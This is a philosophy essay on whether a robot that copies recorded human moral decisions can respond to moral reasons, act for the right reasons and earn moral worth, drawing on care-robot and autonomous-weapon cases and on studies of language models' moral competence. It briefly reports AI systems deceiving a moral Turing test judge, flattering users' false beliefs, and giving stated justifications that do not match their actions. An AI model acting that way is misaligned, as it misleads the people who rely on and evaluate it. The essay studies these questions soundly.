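This suggests a better argument, which can directly use Gudmunsen's point that a capacity concerns what would happen in other circumstances as well as what does happen.

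1. An agent has the capacity to respond to moral reasons if its conduct would change appropriately when the reasons changed.
2. When the reasons change, some relevant fact changes.
3. When a relevant fact changes, the machine finds a different match.
4. The people in the record mostly did what the reasons in their situations required.
5. So the machine's conduct would change with the reasons, about as a competent person's does.
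6. So it has the capacity.

This version contains no claims about what any nurse was thinking. A sceptic can dispute the third premise by arguing that no standard of similarity will reliably pick out the relevant facts, or dispute the first by arguing that responding to a reason takes more than acting appropriately across a range of situations.

If the argument works, it answers the objection from Purves and colleagues, because it involves neither rules nor judgement. It also answers the other sceptics, whom Gudmunsen calls "standardists", who say that machines lack emotions or some other necessary property. He treats moral feeling as only one possible way of responding to moral reasons, and he puts the burden on the sceptics to explain what the machine fails to do. But the argument doesn't answer the objection that an agent must grasp a reason *as* a reason, a requirement that Gudmunsen's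 definition of responsiveness excludes from the start.

### Three changes to the care robot's case

The cinema-goer could rely on people in the room with him, but the people the robot copies are not there, so it has to detect for itself that the current situation resembles the ones they faced. We can test whether it does this by changing one feature of the situation at a time.

Suppose a patient has refused his heart tablets for three days and is now short of breath. He asks the robot not to tell his daughter. A nurse in the record had a similar patient and rang the daughter anyway. Suppose she was right to do so.

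| Change | What a competent nurse would do | What the machine must do to pass |
|---|---|---|
| The tablets are only vitamins, and he is breathing normally | Keep his secret | Drop the old match and find a case in which somebody kept quiet |
| His cardigan is green instead of blue | Ring the daughter | Ignore the cardigan, even when choosing between equally good matches |
| The daughter is in the kitchen and has heard everything | Go and speak to her | Find a case in which danger was no reason to ring, because the relative already knew |

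Removing the danger shows whether the robot's conduct depends on it. A nurse who passes this test would have acted differently if her patient had been safe. The robot passes because it copies one nurse when the patient is in danger and another when the patient is safe. Perhaps the first was anxious and always rang, and the second was easygoing and never did. Then the robot would do the right thing both times, though neither nurse had paid attention to the danger. Such coincidences should mostly cancel out in a large record, but a tester who looked at a single pair of cases would not notice if one had occurred.

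The cardigan can affect the decision when two snapshots match equally well but the people in them did opposite things. A designer might break the tie by choosing the snapshot that shares the most details with the present. If one of the recorded patients also wore green, the robot would then copy his nurse, and the present patient's clothes would determine whether his daughter gets a call. To pass, the robot has to keep irrelevant details out of the tie-break too. A coin toss would do this, but the robot might then change its answer for no reason.

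The case with the daughter in the kitchen is the hardest of the three. The patient is still in danger, still refusing his tablets and still asking for privacy, so every feature that made the original case a good match remains. But the danger is no longer a reason to ring the daughter, because she is in the next room. If the robot only counts shared features, it will ring her anyway.

A robot that always rang would be right in the original case and the cardigan case, and one that never rang would be right in the other two. A robot that tossed a coin would get all four right one time in 16. Across five similar sets of four, its chance of getting every case right falls to 1 in 1,048,576, so a robot that did so would almost certainly not be guessing. It might still be using a shortcut, such as ringing whenever a patient is breathless and nobody else is in the house.

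### Block's lookup table

The idea that appropriate behaviour is enough has a famous counterexample. In "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981), Ned Block imagined a machine that could hold an hour's typed conversation with anyone. Its programmers list every possible opening message and write a sensible reply to each. They then do the same for every possible response to those replies, and so on for the whole hour. During a conversation, the machine finds a listed exchange that matches the conversation so far and prints the next line.

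The table would be absurdly large. If a person could type any of a million messages at each turn, 20 turns would allow 10¹²⁰ different conversations. But Block's argument, like Gudmunsen's, requires only that the machine be logically possible. Block concluded that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking, and that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour.

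Block's machine would also behave well in other circumstances, since its table covers everything anyone might have typed. So we can't answer him by pointing out that the copying machine would do the same. If behaving well in other circumstances isn't enough for intelligence, a sceptic can say that it isn't enough for responsiveness to moral reasons either.

A defender could reply that "responds to" is a weaker notion than "intelligent", since a smoke alarm responds to smoke without being intelligent. But the alarm doesn't respond to smoke as a reason to leave the building, and the sceptic will say that the robot doesn't respond to the patient's breathlessness as a reason either. The two sides are partly using "responds" in different senses. The weaker sense is the useful one for working out whether the robot will leave the patient's daughter alone when it should, but it is not enough for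 giving the robot credit, which depends on motives and moral worth.

The two machines also differ in how they find a match. Block's can compare messages letter by letter, because its table already contains every possible conversation. The copying machine has only a partial record, so in a situation nobody has recorded, it must pick out the patient's breathing and disregard his cardigan. Block's machine never needs this kind of processing. But the more of it the matching step does, the less the machine's success has to do with copying. If the machine copes with the daughter in the kitchen because a trained network understands households, we have learned more about the network than about the record.

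### Whose sensitivity is it?

Even if the matching step works well, someone could object that the sensitivity to moral reasons belongs to the recorded nurses and the robot merely passes it on. Gudmunsen replies that relying on tools doesn't make a response any less one's own. A person who uses a calculator still acts on the result, and someone who sees an injustice on television can still respond to it. He accepts that the machine would be helpless without its database, but says a person would be equally helpless after a lobotomy.

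The comparison with the calculator is weaker than it looks. Someone who adds up a bill with a calculator leaves only the arithmetic to it. She knows why the total matters and will be suspicious if a sandwich comes to £400. The copying machine, by contrast, takes the verdict itself from past human decisions and has nothing to check it against.

Organisations may be a better comparison. Gudmunsen says that a group can respond to moral reasons because it consists of people who do. When a hospital changes its visiting hours because relatives are distressed, we can say that the hospital responded to their distress, even though individual staff noticed it. We might think of the copying machine as a very large group made up of the people whose decisions it copies. But unlike the hospital's staff, who can see today's relatives, the nurses in the record can't see today's patient.

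If an engineer disconnects the sensor that detects breathlessness, the recorded decisions are unchanged, but the robot can no longer tell the heart patient from the man who skipped his vitamins. If she instead replaces the recorded decisions with coin tosses, the robot still detects everything but acts at random. So the credit for the sensitivity belongs partly to the robot, which detects the danger, and partly to the people in the record, who decided what to do about such dangers.

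Their contribution also distinguishes the robot from one that behaves well by accident. If a random number generator happened to produce the same record, entry for entry, the robot would behave identically, but the patients' danger would not help explain why the entries were "ring". In the real record, the entries are mostly "ring" because nurses saw that their patients were in danger. The robot therefore has a connection to moral reasons that the random version lacks, though the connection runs through decisions the nurses have already made.

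### Uniforms and legitimate targets

The philosopher Seumas Miller doubts that a machine's own contribution can ever be about what matters morally. In *Machine Learning, Morality and Law*, a set of lecture slides, he starts with a spam filter that discards emails containing the words "lottery winner". The phrase is a proxy for fraud, meaning that it usually accompanies fraud. The filter checks only for the phrase, so a swindler who finds out how it works will use other words.

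Weapons raise the same problem with higher stakes. The laws of war allow soldiers to attack combatants but not civilians, and a machine might identify combatants by their uniforms and weapons. Miller argues that such a machine will necessarily kill an innocent civilian who is armed and in uniform, and spare a combatant in ordinary clothes. A moral agent also goes by uniforms, but only as a rule of thumb that other facts can override.

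1. Computers detect only physical properties.
2. Moral properties, such as being a legitimate target, are not reducible to physical ones.
3. So a computer can at best comply with a physical proxy for a moral requirement.
4. A proxy and what it stands for can come apart.
5. When they do, the machine follows the proxy and a moral agent does not.

In Miller's view, learning from past decisions doesn't help, because it embeds those decisions in the algorithm through proxies, along with any moral mistakes people made.

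But soldiers also depend on physical signs. Light reflected from a uniform reaches a soldier's eye much as it reaches a camera, and she has no separate sense that detects legitimate targets. She differs from the camera in that she will disregard the uniform when she sees that its wearer has dropped his rifle and raised his hands. The record could contain soldiers who held their fire for that reason. A machine that copied one of them would also hold its fire, so it need not rely on any single proxy.

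Miller's second premise doesn't rule this out. Even if "legitimate target" doesn't mean the same as any physical description, two people can't differ in whether they are legitimate targets unless they also differ in some other way. A machine that detected enough of those differences could in principle sort people correctly. Miller has a good case that no short list of signs will do, because a list can't cover everything a commander might have to consider, but he hasn't shown that a machine can use only short lists. So testing is the way to find out whether a given machine follows the wrong sign.

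Researchers have started to look for proxies inside language models. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) examined 14 models to see whether neurons that appear to deal with morality respond to moral standards, or to cue words and subject matter. In one test, on sentences without the cue, the candidate neurons affected moral contrasts more than other normative contrasts in only 4 of the 14 models, and in only 2 after adjusting for the size of the contrasts. Even the remaining effect tracked the subject matter of the moral sentences more than the moral standard. A network like this might react to stories about hospitals and betrayals whether or not anyone in them had done wrong.

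The copying machine can therefore respond to moral reasons in Gudmunsen's sense if its matching step detects the facts that matter and accounts for cases where one fact cancels another. A large record of past decisions doesn't guarantee that the matching step will do this.

### Why agreement on verdicts is not enough

The obvious way to test a machine is to compare its verdicts with people's. In 2000 Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser discussed a moral Turing test, in which a judge questions a person and a machine about morality and tries to tell which is which. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) describes a related test, which a system passes if it resolves dilemmas in much the same way as an ethicist. *Contesting Artificial Moral Agents* (2026) suggests that a machine that passes the moral Turing test may truly be a moral agent.

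In "Against the Moral Turing Test" (2016), Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz argued that imitation is the wrong basis for judging a machine's morality. A system might pass a moral Turing test by deceiving the judge or by covering up poor reasoning, and a system that could do better than people would have to behave worse to seem human. They wanted designers to verify a system instead, by building it so that others can inspect its reasoning and predict what it will do.

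The copying robot is an ideal candidate for the moral Turing test, since everything it says comes from a person. If a judge asked why it rang the daughter, it would give a nurse's answer. Passing would show only that the record of human decisions was good. Verification would be harder, because an engineer could prove that the robot always copies the nearest case without knowing whether that case was the right one to copy.

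Experiments with language models suggest that judges often rely on features unrelated to morality. In *A moral Turing test*, people read justifications for moral and non-moral choices and guessed whether a person or a model had written them. They were right more often than chance but less than 75 per cent of the time. Typos, length and first-person pronouns influenced their guesses. They were also less likely to agree with a justification if they believed a machine had written it, whoever the real author was. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), participants rated a model's moral evaluations above people's, but the model failed the test because they could tell which evaluations were its own. A system can therefore fail the test without reasoning worse than a person.

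Comparing verdicts directly avoids the problem of typos, but it takes a lot of cases. A system that errs in one case in a hundred has a 37 per cent chance of making no mistakes in 100 randomly chosen cases. To be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below one in a thousand, a tester would need about 3,000 cases in a row without an error. Even then, the result would apply only to the kinds of case she had sampled. A robot that rings when patients are in danger and one that rings when they are breathless will agree about every patient whose danger shows in his breathing. The tester could distinguish them with one patient who has a dangerous heart condition but isn't breathless.

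### The facsimile problem

Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities made a similar point about language models in *Nature* in February 2026. Their paper, *A Roadmap for Evaluating Moral Competence in Large Language Models*, distinguishes moral performance from moral competence. A model performs well if its outputs are morally appropriate, and is competent if it bases them on morally relevant considerations. The "facsimile problem" is that a model may imitate moral reasoning without real understanding, and we can't tell from its outputs alone. *El gran problema no es que la IA mienta*, an article in the Spanish newspaper OKDIARIO, compares such a model to a pupil who passes an exam by copying from a classmate.

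A language model may have been trained on most published dilemmas and discussions of them. The team therefore recommends unfamiliar cases that would expose a shortcut. In one, a man donates sperm so that his son can have a child. This sounds like incest because the son will raise his genetic half-sibling, but the moral considerations are different. A model that condemned the donation as incest would probably be reacting to words and relationships associated with the taboo.

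They also recommend changing one detail at a time, including some that matter morally and some that don't. Joshua May, one of the paper's authors, told his university's news site, the UAB Reporter (2026), that a model that makes predictions without responding to the relevant reasons is not competent. In the site's example, deceiving a spouse is usually wrong but may be fine when planning a surprise party, and it makes no difference whether it happens on a Monday or a Tuesday. The surprise party matters morally, like the missing danger, while the day of the week is irrelevant, like the cardigan.

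The copying machine's explanations are facsimiles by design, because it repeats reasons it never worked out. But its choice of a match could still depend on morally relevant features, in which case its conduct would meet the team's definition of competence in one respect. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) describes a stricter standard, under which the process behind a moral output should be structured like the reasoning the output appears to reflect. The copying machine would fail this standard because it looks for a similar patient, whereas a nurse weighs a patient's wishes against his safety. The stricter standard would also exclude a person who does the right thing from habit.

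### What tests that vary the reasons have found

Results from language models are indirect evidence about a copying machine, but they bear on whether a computer could do the matching. The most encouraging results concern models' ability to list the considerations that matter in a case. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) had frontier models write marking schemes for moral analyses of cases and compared them with human-written ones. The models' schemes included 83 to 89 per cent of the considerations in the human schemes, and at least 2.26 times as many distinct relevant considerations overall. The paper concludes that recent reports of poor moral reasoning in models were overstated.

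Those reports include Kilov and colleagues' finding that models did worse when nobody had highlighted the relevant features for them. A longer list of considerations doesn't fully solve this problem, because the robot must also decide which ones apply to the patient in front of it. *MoReBench* (2025), a test of how models reason about moral cases, measures some of this ability. Its marking guidelines give credit for leaving out irrelevant factors and for naming important defeaters, meaning facts that would change how the reasoning should go. A model would earn such credit for mentioning that the daughter might already know, but mentioning this in an essay is easier than noticing her in the kitchen.

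The results are less reassuring when researchers change the cases themselves. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) asked models, including the now old GPT-4.1 and Qwen 2.5, who was at fault in personal conflicts, and then altered the narrator's account. Verdicts that spread the blame changed 2.7 times as often as verdicts that blamed one party. When narrators criticised themselves, the models blamed them more, and they tended to do the same when narrators justified themselves.

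Some of those changes may have been reasonable. If a man admits that he always behaves like this, his admission changes the tone, but it is also evidence about him. The paper acknowledges that its alterations mix new moral evidence with rhetoric, so it can't show how much of the instability was a mistake. To find out, a tester would have to change the tone and the facts separately.

Models also respond to changes that are plainly irrelevant. Haas and colleagues cite a study in which models gave different and sometimes opposite answers to identical questions, depending on whether they had to choose from a list or reply briefly in their own words. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* notes that models trained to please human raters may learn to match a user's beliefs, even false ones. If the patient's son believed that his father had no right to privacy, a robot with this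 fault would start to agree with him. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* treats such failures as a reason against crediting current models with robust moral competence, even when their answers are persuasive.

A model's stated reasons can also differ from what it does. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) classified the explanations of 13 models using the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. Nearly all the explanations were at the top two stages, where people appeal to rights and general principles, although most people don't reason that way. Some models chose actions that didn't match their stated justifications. The paper calls this "moral ventriloquism" and attributes it to training, but notes that the evidence is only correlational. It proposes a further test using dilemmas in which the most impressive-sounding response conflicts with the logically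 correct action.

Another approach is to cross-examine the model. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* challenges the individual steps of a model's argument, on the theory that a mere imitation should break down under questioning. This could expose a model that had learned only the style of moral argument. It would work less well against a copying machine with a good record, because nurses have often had to defend their decisions to relatives and managers, and the machine could repeat what they said.

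The copying machine would also be easier to examine because its designers could have it report which snapshot it used. Suppose it doesn't make a call when the daughter is in the kitchen. A tester could look up the snapshot and see whether the nurse in it also had a relative in the next room. If she had forgotten to call, the machine did the right thing by luck.

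## Acting for the right reason: what moves the copier

The district nurse might say that she rang the heart patient's daughter because the patient would otherwise have come to harm. The care robot will repeat her answer if somebody asks why it rang. An engineer who had watched the search run would say that the robot rang because a nurse once rang in a similar case. Both answers can be correct, because the danger to the patient is the normative reason that made the call right, and the engineer is describing what led the robot to make it. Even if the robot's conduct changes with the moral reasons as a competent person's would, we don't yet know which reason it acts on, or whether it acts on one at all.

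### Three accounts of the machine's reason

The engineer's answer fits how the machine works. If someone tampers with the nurse's snapshot so that it shows her keeping quiet, the robot no longer rings, even though the patient is just as short of breath as before. Tampering with the file would not affect the nurse's own judgment.

People also act on facts of this kind. A father gives his feverish daughter five millilitres of medicine because that is the dose on the label, without knowing why it is the right amount. But he follows the label because he wants her to get better, and he would stop if she came out in a rash. The robot has no such further aim. Its designers may have made it copy nurses because they care about patients, but that would be the designers' concern, not the robot's.

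On a more generous account, the robot's reasons are the features that produced the match. The robot used that snapshot only because its own patient was breathless and had refused his tablets. Those facts therefore explain the call, even though the robot relied on the record to make it. Similarly, a nurse who follows a protocol for chest pain still acts because of the chest pain.

The difficulty is that breathlessness counts in favour of ringing for the nurse, but in the robot's matching step it counts in favour of a snapshot. The robot would have made the same match whatever the person in the snapshot did, even if she had gone home without telling anyone. *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler 2025) illustrates the difference with Aleks, who can take a short way home that will injure a bystander or a longer one that will hurt nobody. Noticing that the injury is morally relevant is different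 from treating it as a consideration against the short route, and Semler thinks that responding to moral reasons takes both. The matching step gives the robot something like the first ability, but only the matching step and the record together could give it the second.

Perhaps we should count them together, since human brains may also handle noticing and responding separately. Even so, the robot would not share the nurse's reason. She may have thought only about her patient's heart, but the match also depended on how lucid he was and on his request for privacy. If the features that produced the match are the robot's reasons, then one of its reasons for ringing was that he had asked it not to.

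The robot can't simply inherit the nurse's reason, either. Suppose two nurses in matching situations keep a patient's secret, one out of respect for him and the other to avoid an argument with his son. Their snapshots are the same, so the robot goes through the same steps whichever nurse it copies, and nothing in it makes its reason respect in one case and cowardice in the other. Nor can the robot act on what either nurse was thinking, because it has no access to that. This counts against the view that the robot's reason depends on where the decision came from, much as a borrowed name refers to whoever first had it.

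The third account is that the robot has no motivating reasons, because it has no attitudes. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, imagines a robot that offers to carry a person's heavy shopping. Véliz says the person's struggle is only an instruction to the robot, which has no wish to relieve her arms and no idea how sore arms feel. We can only program an algorithm to help, not persuade it with reasons as we can a person.

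A copying machine might seem to pass this test, but the quality of an argument would affect its behavior only through the argument's effect on the person it copies. If the daughter argued with the robot about her father's privacy, the robot would treat her argument as part of the situation and look for a past case in which a nurse had heard something similar. If that nurse gave way, the robot would too, and it would appear persuaded.

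Purves, Jenkins and Strawser reach the same conclusion as Véliz from theories of action. On one common theory, an agent acts for a reason when a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it lead to the act. On another, the agent must take some consideration to count in favour of the act, which seems to require a belief, or at least that the consideration strikes the agent as important. Purves and his colleagues hold that machines cannot have these attitudes.

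But if belief and desire are defined by what they do, they may not require feeling. Semler points out that the leading theories of belief don't mention feeling. Kaitlyn believes that Switzerland is a country, and this belief helps explain why she takes her passport to Zurich, but holding it need not feel like anything. Similarly, Thea can want a marker to write on a whiteboard without any sensation of wanting. A state in a machine could also be a belief or a desire if it guided the machine's actions in the right way.

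A nurse who wants her patient to take his tablets might try tea, then a joke, then a liquid version, and then ring the doctor, choosing each step because she thinks it might work. The care robot could do the same things in the same order by copying her. But if the situation changed so that a different past case matched it better, the robot would switch to what somebody else did, whether or not that was likely to get the tablets taken. Its one consistent aim is to do what a person did in the most similar case. So if the robot has a desire, it is a desire to copy, and the engineer was right about its reason.

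If a robot had some state that worked as guilt does in people, and that state led it to treat similar patients differently after a bad decision, this would suggest that it had an aim beyond copying. The copying machine would apologise in a nurse's words but still make the same match the next morning.

### Who deserves credit for doing right

Moral worth is the credit an agent deserves for doing the right thing for the right reasons. The standard example comes from Immanuel Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). A shopkeeper charges everyone the same price, so that even a child can safely buy from him, but he does so because a reputation for honesty is good for business. Kant thought the shopkeeper's fair pricing had no moral worth, because only an act done from duty has any.

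The robot does right only as long as the people in its record did, much as the shopkeeper is honest only as long as honesty pays. Unlike him, it gains nothing by its conduct, so it isn't selfish. But for Kant, the lack of a selfish motive is not enough. He denied moral worth even to people who help others merely because they enjoy it. A machine with no notion of duty could not meet his standard.

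Nomy Arpaly's account in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003) looks more promising for the machine. She discusses Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn, who travels down the Mississippi with Jim, a man escaping from slavery. Huck has grown up believing that helping Jim is a kind of theft, and he decides to turn Jim in. But when two armed men ask who is on his raft, he lets them think it is his father with smallpox. Afterwards he feels he was too weak to do what he believed was right.

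Arpaly thinks Huck deserves credit. Huck has spent many days with Jim, listening to him talk about his hopes and his children, and has come to see him as a person. This moves Huck to protect Jim, though he accepts no principle that tells him to. In a passage Véliz quotes, Arpaly says an agent is praiseworthy when the reasons she acts on "are identical to the reasons for which the action is right".

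So on Arpaly's account, the copying machine's lack of moral principles doesn't disqualify it. But Huck also cares about Jim. Another boy on the same raft might feel nothing about Jim and mislead the armed men only because he once saw somebody else do so in a similar situation. Jim would be just as safe with this boy, who resembles the machine, but few people would give him the credit they give Huck.

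Julia Markovits's "Acting for the Right Reasons" (2010) defends a similar view, that an act has moral worth when the agent's motivating reasons coincide with the reasons that make the act right. The implications for the robot depend on which account of its motives is correct. If it rings the patient's daughter because a nurse once rang in a similar case, its act has no moral worth, since the nurse's call is not what makes ringing right. If its reasons are the features that made the two cases match, they coincide at best partly with the right ones, because they include the danger that made the call right but also the patient's request for privacy, which counted against it. If the robot has no motivating reasons, it has none that could coincide with the right ones.

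Paulina Sliwa argues for a stricter view in "Moral Worth and Moral Knowledge" (2016), on which an agent must be moved by a concern to do what is right and must know that the act is right. This view is appealing because it rules out a kind of luck. Suppose a nurse keeps every secret that patients ask her to keep, simply because they ask. When she keeps quiet about the man who skipped a vitamin, she acts for the right reason, since his request is part of what makes her silence right. But she can't tell when a request is a good enough reason, so the same habit would have led her to keep quiet about the heart patient.

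On Sliwa's view, Huck's act has no moral worth, because he doesn't know that he is doing right and even believes he is doing wrong. That seems harsh, and a defender may have to say that we admire Huck's character without giving him full credit for the act.

The robot does badly on this view too. A snapshot shows what the nurse did but not whether she was right. The machine's designers could label each snapshot with whether an ethicist approved. If the labels were accurate enough, the robot might have something like knowledge that an act was right, but it would still need to care about doing what is right. Sparks's *Machines and Moral Judgment* describes part of what is missing: in making a moral judgement, an agent steps back from its own motivations and asks whether it would be right to act on them. Sparks argues that a system trained to predict people's moral judgements would lack this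 distance and would only be "aping" them. The robot can't ask whether copying is right in the present case. It can only find a snapshot of a nurse who doubted whether to follow a colleague's example, and copy what she did.

A lack of moral worth need not bother the patient, whose daughter arrives in time whatever moved the robot to ring her. Purves and colleagues observe in a note that if a weapon behaved admirably, there might be nobody to praise, but that this "merit gap" seems much less serious than having nobody to blame when a weapon does wrong. Similarly, it isn't wrong to buy bread from Kant's shopkeeper. Anyone who objects to using the machine because it lacks moral worth has to show that some decisions must be made for the right reasons.

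### Matters of life and death

Purves and colleagues try to show this for war. Their first argument was that machines cannot exercise moral judgement because nobody can codify it. Their second applies even to a machine that never reaches a wrong verdict.

1. Anyone who makes a decision about life and death must make it for the right reasons.
2. A machine cannot act for the right reasons, because it cannot act for reasons at all.
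3. So a machine that decides whom to kill violates this requirement, even if it kills only legitimate targets.
4. So there is always a moral reason not to give machines such decisions.

Purves and colleagues base the first premise on just war theory, which concerns when and how it is permissible to fight. The theory traditionally requires a state to go to war with the right intention as well as a just cause, so a government that repels an invasion only to win the next election does not meet this requirement. Purves and colleagues extend the requirement to soldiers, citing Thomas Nagel and Peter Asaro in support. Dombrovszki (2021), in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, says that this extension is not part of the traditional theory.

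Their main example is a sociopath who joins the army of a country defending itself against invasion, perhaps because he loves following orders. He takes no pleasure in hurting people, but he does not see harm to others as a reason against an act. He attacks only combatants, uses no more force than the rules allow, and kills many enemy soldiers. Purves and colleagues expect readers to object to sending him, and they argue that an autonomous weapon is no different. They also describe a racist soldier who obeys the same rules but fights because he hates the enemy's ethnic group.

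They borrow another example from Agnieszka Jaworska and Julie Tannenbaum to show that a motive can change what someone has done. A man who gives Mary flowers to cheer her up is being generous, but if he gives them to make her boyfriend jealous, he is being spiteful. Similarly, the nurse is being kind when she returns in the evening with tea. The robot's tea may be just as welcome, but it is hard to call bringing it an act of kindness.

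The sociopath example is persuasive, but it isn't clear that his reasons are what trouble us. Although he is said to keep the rules, most people would worry about what he might do when the rules ran out or when he came home. A weapon that only works on a battlefield would not raise all the same worries. His indifference is also insulting in a way that a machine's may not be, because he is a person who looks at other people and sees nothing that matters. Nobody feels insulted by a landslide. Purves and colleagues can answer that an autonomous weapon, unlike a landslide, selects its victims.

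A related argument is based on what soldiers owe one another. On this view, soldiers give up their right not to be attacked only to opponents who can reason about moral considerations and grasp the value of a life. A machine can't do this, so it lacks the permission to kill that a human enemy has. This explains why a machine might wrong the person it kills even when the killing is lawful. But the argument depends on an agreement that few soldiers would recognise, and many might prefer an enemy that made fewer mistakes.

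The conclusion of the right-reasons argument is also weaker than it sounds. Purves and colleagues think there is always a reason against autonomous weapons, but they don't support an absolute ban because other considerations can outweigh that reason, for instance if the weapons made far fewer mistakes than soldiers. They also accept an odd consequence for landmines. A mine with sensors that could distinguish a soldier from a child would select its victims without the right reasons, so it would be open to an objection that doesn't apply to an ordinary mine, which doesn't select victims. They still think the mine with sensors would be better at sparing civilians.

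The care robot may be open to the objection too, since a patient might die if it keeps his secret. Purves and colleagues hope to exempt driverless cars because the cars have a peaceful purpose and will rarely have to make a lethal choice. A care robot also has a peaceful purpose, though it would face serious danger more often than most cars. But Purves and colleagues say they would not be very worried if their argument ruled out driverless cars as well, because no machine should make such decisions unless it meets a high standard.

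### Replies from Dombrovszki and Young

Dombrovszki rejects the contrast with cars. Combatants are legitimate targets, so he thinks that only accidental killings of noncombatants should count when we compare how often cars and weapons make lethal decisions. By that measure the difference is slight, though he admits that weapons are still worse. Weapons, like cars, can also serve a good purpose, since an army fighting a just war would use them to protect innocent people and end the war sooner.

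The point about purpose is fair, but he leaves lawful killings out of his count, which assumes that the sociopath's conduct on the battlefield was unobjectionable. Purves and colleagues would dispute that, because they also object to lawful killings if nobody decides on them for the right reasons.

His second reply is more damaging. Military commanders bear responsibility for what they order, so it may be enough for them to have the right intention. Purves and colleagues answer a similar objection by comparing soldiers with police officers, whose motives we care about even when they are carrying out official duties. But we also care whether an officer's arrest was lawful, and a bad motive doesn't always make the arrest wrong. If Dombrovszki is right, the care robot could similarly rely on the good intentions of the clinic that uses it. However, the clinic intended only that the robot should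 treat patients well in general. It did not decide anything about this patient, and Purves and colleagues apply the requirement to each decision.

Dombrovszki also says that the resemblance to a sociopath is deliberate, because armies want machines that carry out instructions precisely and have no moral sense to interfere. This explains why someone would build such a weapon but doesn't answer the objection, since an army might want sociopathic soldiers for the same reason.

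Garry Young's *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) compares autonomous weapons with real soldiers, who don't always act for the right reasons. A weapon can't act for right or wrong reasons. Young concludes that such weapons are morally preferable to regular troops, who are likely but not certain to act well. He thinks that if we look only at reasons for acting, we should prefer human soldiers only if they are ideal. Even then, the weapons might save enough lives to be the better choice.

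| Who fires | For the right reasons? | For the wrong reasons? |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal soldier | Always | Never |
| Regular soldier | Usually | Sometimes |
| Racist soldier | Never | Always |
| Sociopathic soldier | Never | Never |
| Autonomous weapon | Never | Never |

Young's conclusion depends on how bad it is to kill for no reason compared with killing for a bad one. Let *w* be the badness of a killing done for the wrong reason, *n* the badness of one done for no reason, and *h* the share of a soldier's killings that he does for the wrong reason. If his other killings are for the right reasons, then on this score alone the weapon is preferable only if

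*n* < *hw*

If killing for no reason is a tenth as bad as killing from hatred, the weapon is preferable when soldiers act from bad motives more than 10 per cent of the time. It is preferable to every regular army, including one whose soldiers act from bad motives one time in a thousand, only if *n* is practically zero. But the sociopath example is an argument that *n* is not zero, because people object to the sociopath's killing even though he kills for no moral reason. Young and his opponents therefore disagree mainly about whether the absence of good reasons is bad in itself.

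Young also considers whether a weapon's behaviour might directly express its commanders' reasons for deploying it, and he does not think this would justify preferring troops.

A copying weapon would not have the full advantage Young describes. Suppose its record includes the racist soldier, who once fired on a distant figure when a more careful soldier would have waited. The weapon matches a new situation to that one and fires. It has no hatred of its own, but it shoots somebody it would have spared if the soldier had not hated his enemies. The table leaves this out because it covers only the shooter's reasons.

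### How much the right reasons are worth

On his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions, the legal scholar John Danaher imagines a choice between a soldier and a machine. The soldier has sound moral judgement but is slow and makes mistakes about the facts, so he picks a morally inappropriate target 20 per cent of the time. The machine can't use moral reasons to guide its decisions but picks an inappropriate target only 5 per cent of the time. Danaher asks whether we should favour the soldier just because he acts on sound moral judgement. Critics of the right-reasons argument say no, and Danaher thinks their case is even stronger given how imperfect many people are.

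The percentages are invented, but we can use them to work out how much the right reasons would have to matter. Out of 100 targets, the soldier would choose 20 wrongly and the machine 5. Suppose attacking one wrong target has a badness of 1, and making a decision without the right reasons has a badness of *r*. The soldier's total is 20 if he always acts for the right reasons, and the machine's is 5 + 100*r*. The soldier is the better choice only if *r* is greater than 0.15. That means about seven decisions made without the right reasons would have to be as bad as attacking one person who should have been spared.

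Some people will find that absurd, while others will object to measuring the two on one scale. Purves and colleagues could accept the machine in this case without giving up their argument, since they allow that fewer mistakes can outweigh the missing reasons. The comparison is harder for them if the numbers are close. If the soldier were wrong 6 per cent of the time and the machine 5, any *r* above 0.01 would favour the soldier. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) reports that some people claim autonomous weapons will make warfare more ethical. Whether they would depends on their error rates and on *r*, and Danaher's example simply assumes the error rates.

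*r* is presumably smaller for the care robot. The robot mostly decides whether to make phone calls, and a patient might reasonably prefer a machine that calls his daughter at the right times to a well-meaning nurse who often gets it wrong.

### Does acting for a reason take feeling?

The sociopath feels nothing for the people he kills, which may suggest that machines can't act for moral reasons because they have no feelings at all. Semler notes that Jenkins and Purves later joined Brian Talbot in arguing that robots can't act for reasons because they aren't conscious.

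Véliz gives the fullest case for this view. Philosophers of mind use "zombie" for an imaginary being that is physically identical to a person but has no conscious experience. Véliz's moral zombies would give to charity, keep promises, betray friends and insult strangers just as people do, but would never feel guilt, sympathy or pain. Algorithms resemble them in some of the work they do.

1. To act for a moral reason, an agent must value something.
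2. A being that cannot feel cannot value anything.
3. Algorithms cannot feel.
4. So algorithms cannot act for moral reasons.

Véliz says that, for a machine, a value is only an item on a list, perhaps with a number to show its importance. When people think about hurting someone, they remember what pain is like, and this helps to motivate them. Suppose a woman asks a moral zombie to stop standing on her foot because it hurts. The zombie steps back, but it has never felt pain, and Véliz doubts that it is responding to the woman's reason.

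Véliz describes a person who distrusts her own deepest convictions and imitates other people instead. Véliz finds this person less admirable for it but still counts her as a moral agent. So on this view, a human being could use the copying machine's method and remain a moral agent, because that person could still feel.

Semler rejects the second premise. She uses "consciousness" to mean felt experience, including pleasure, pain and neutral experiences such as seeing a square. An agent without it, she argues, could still believe that helping a stranger is right and want to do what is right. If that belief and desire led it to help, it would have acted for a moral reason. People sometimes do the right thing without any pleasant feeling to encourage them, or against their feelings. Such an agent also wouldn't have to be selfish. It might have fewer selfish desires than people do, because it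 would get no enjoyment from satisfying them.

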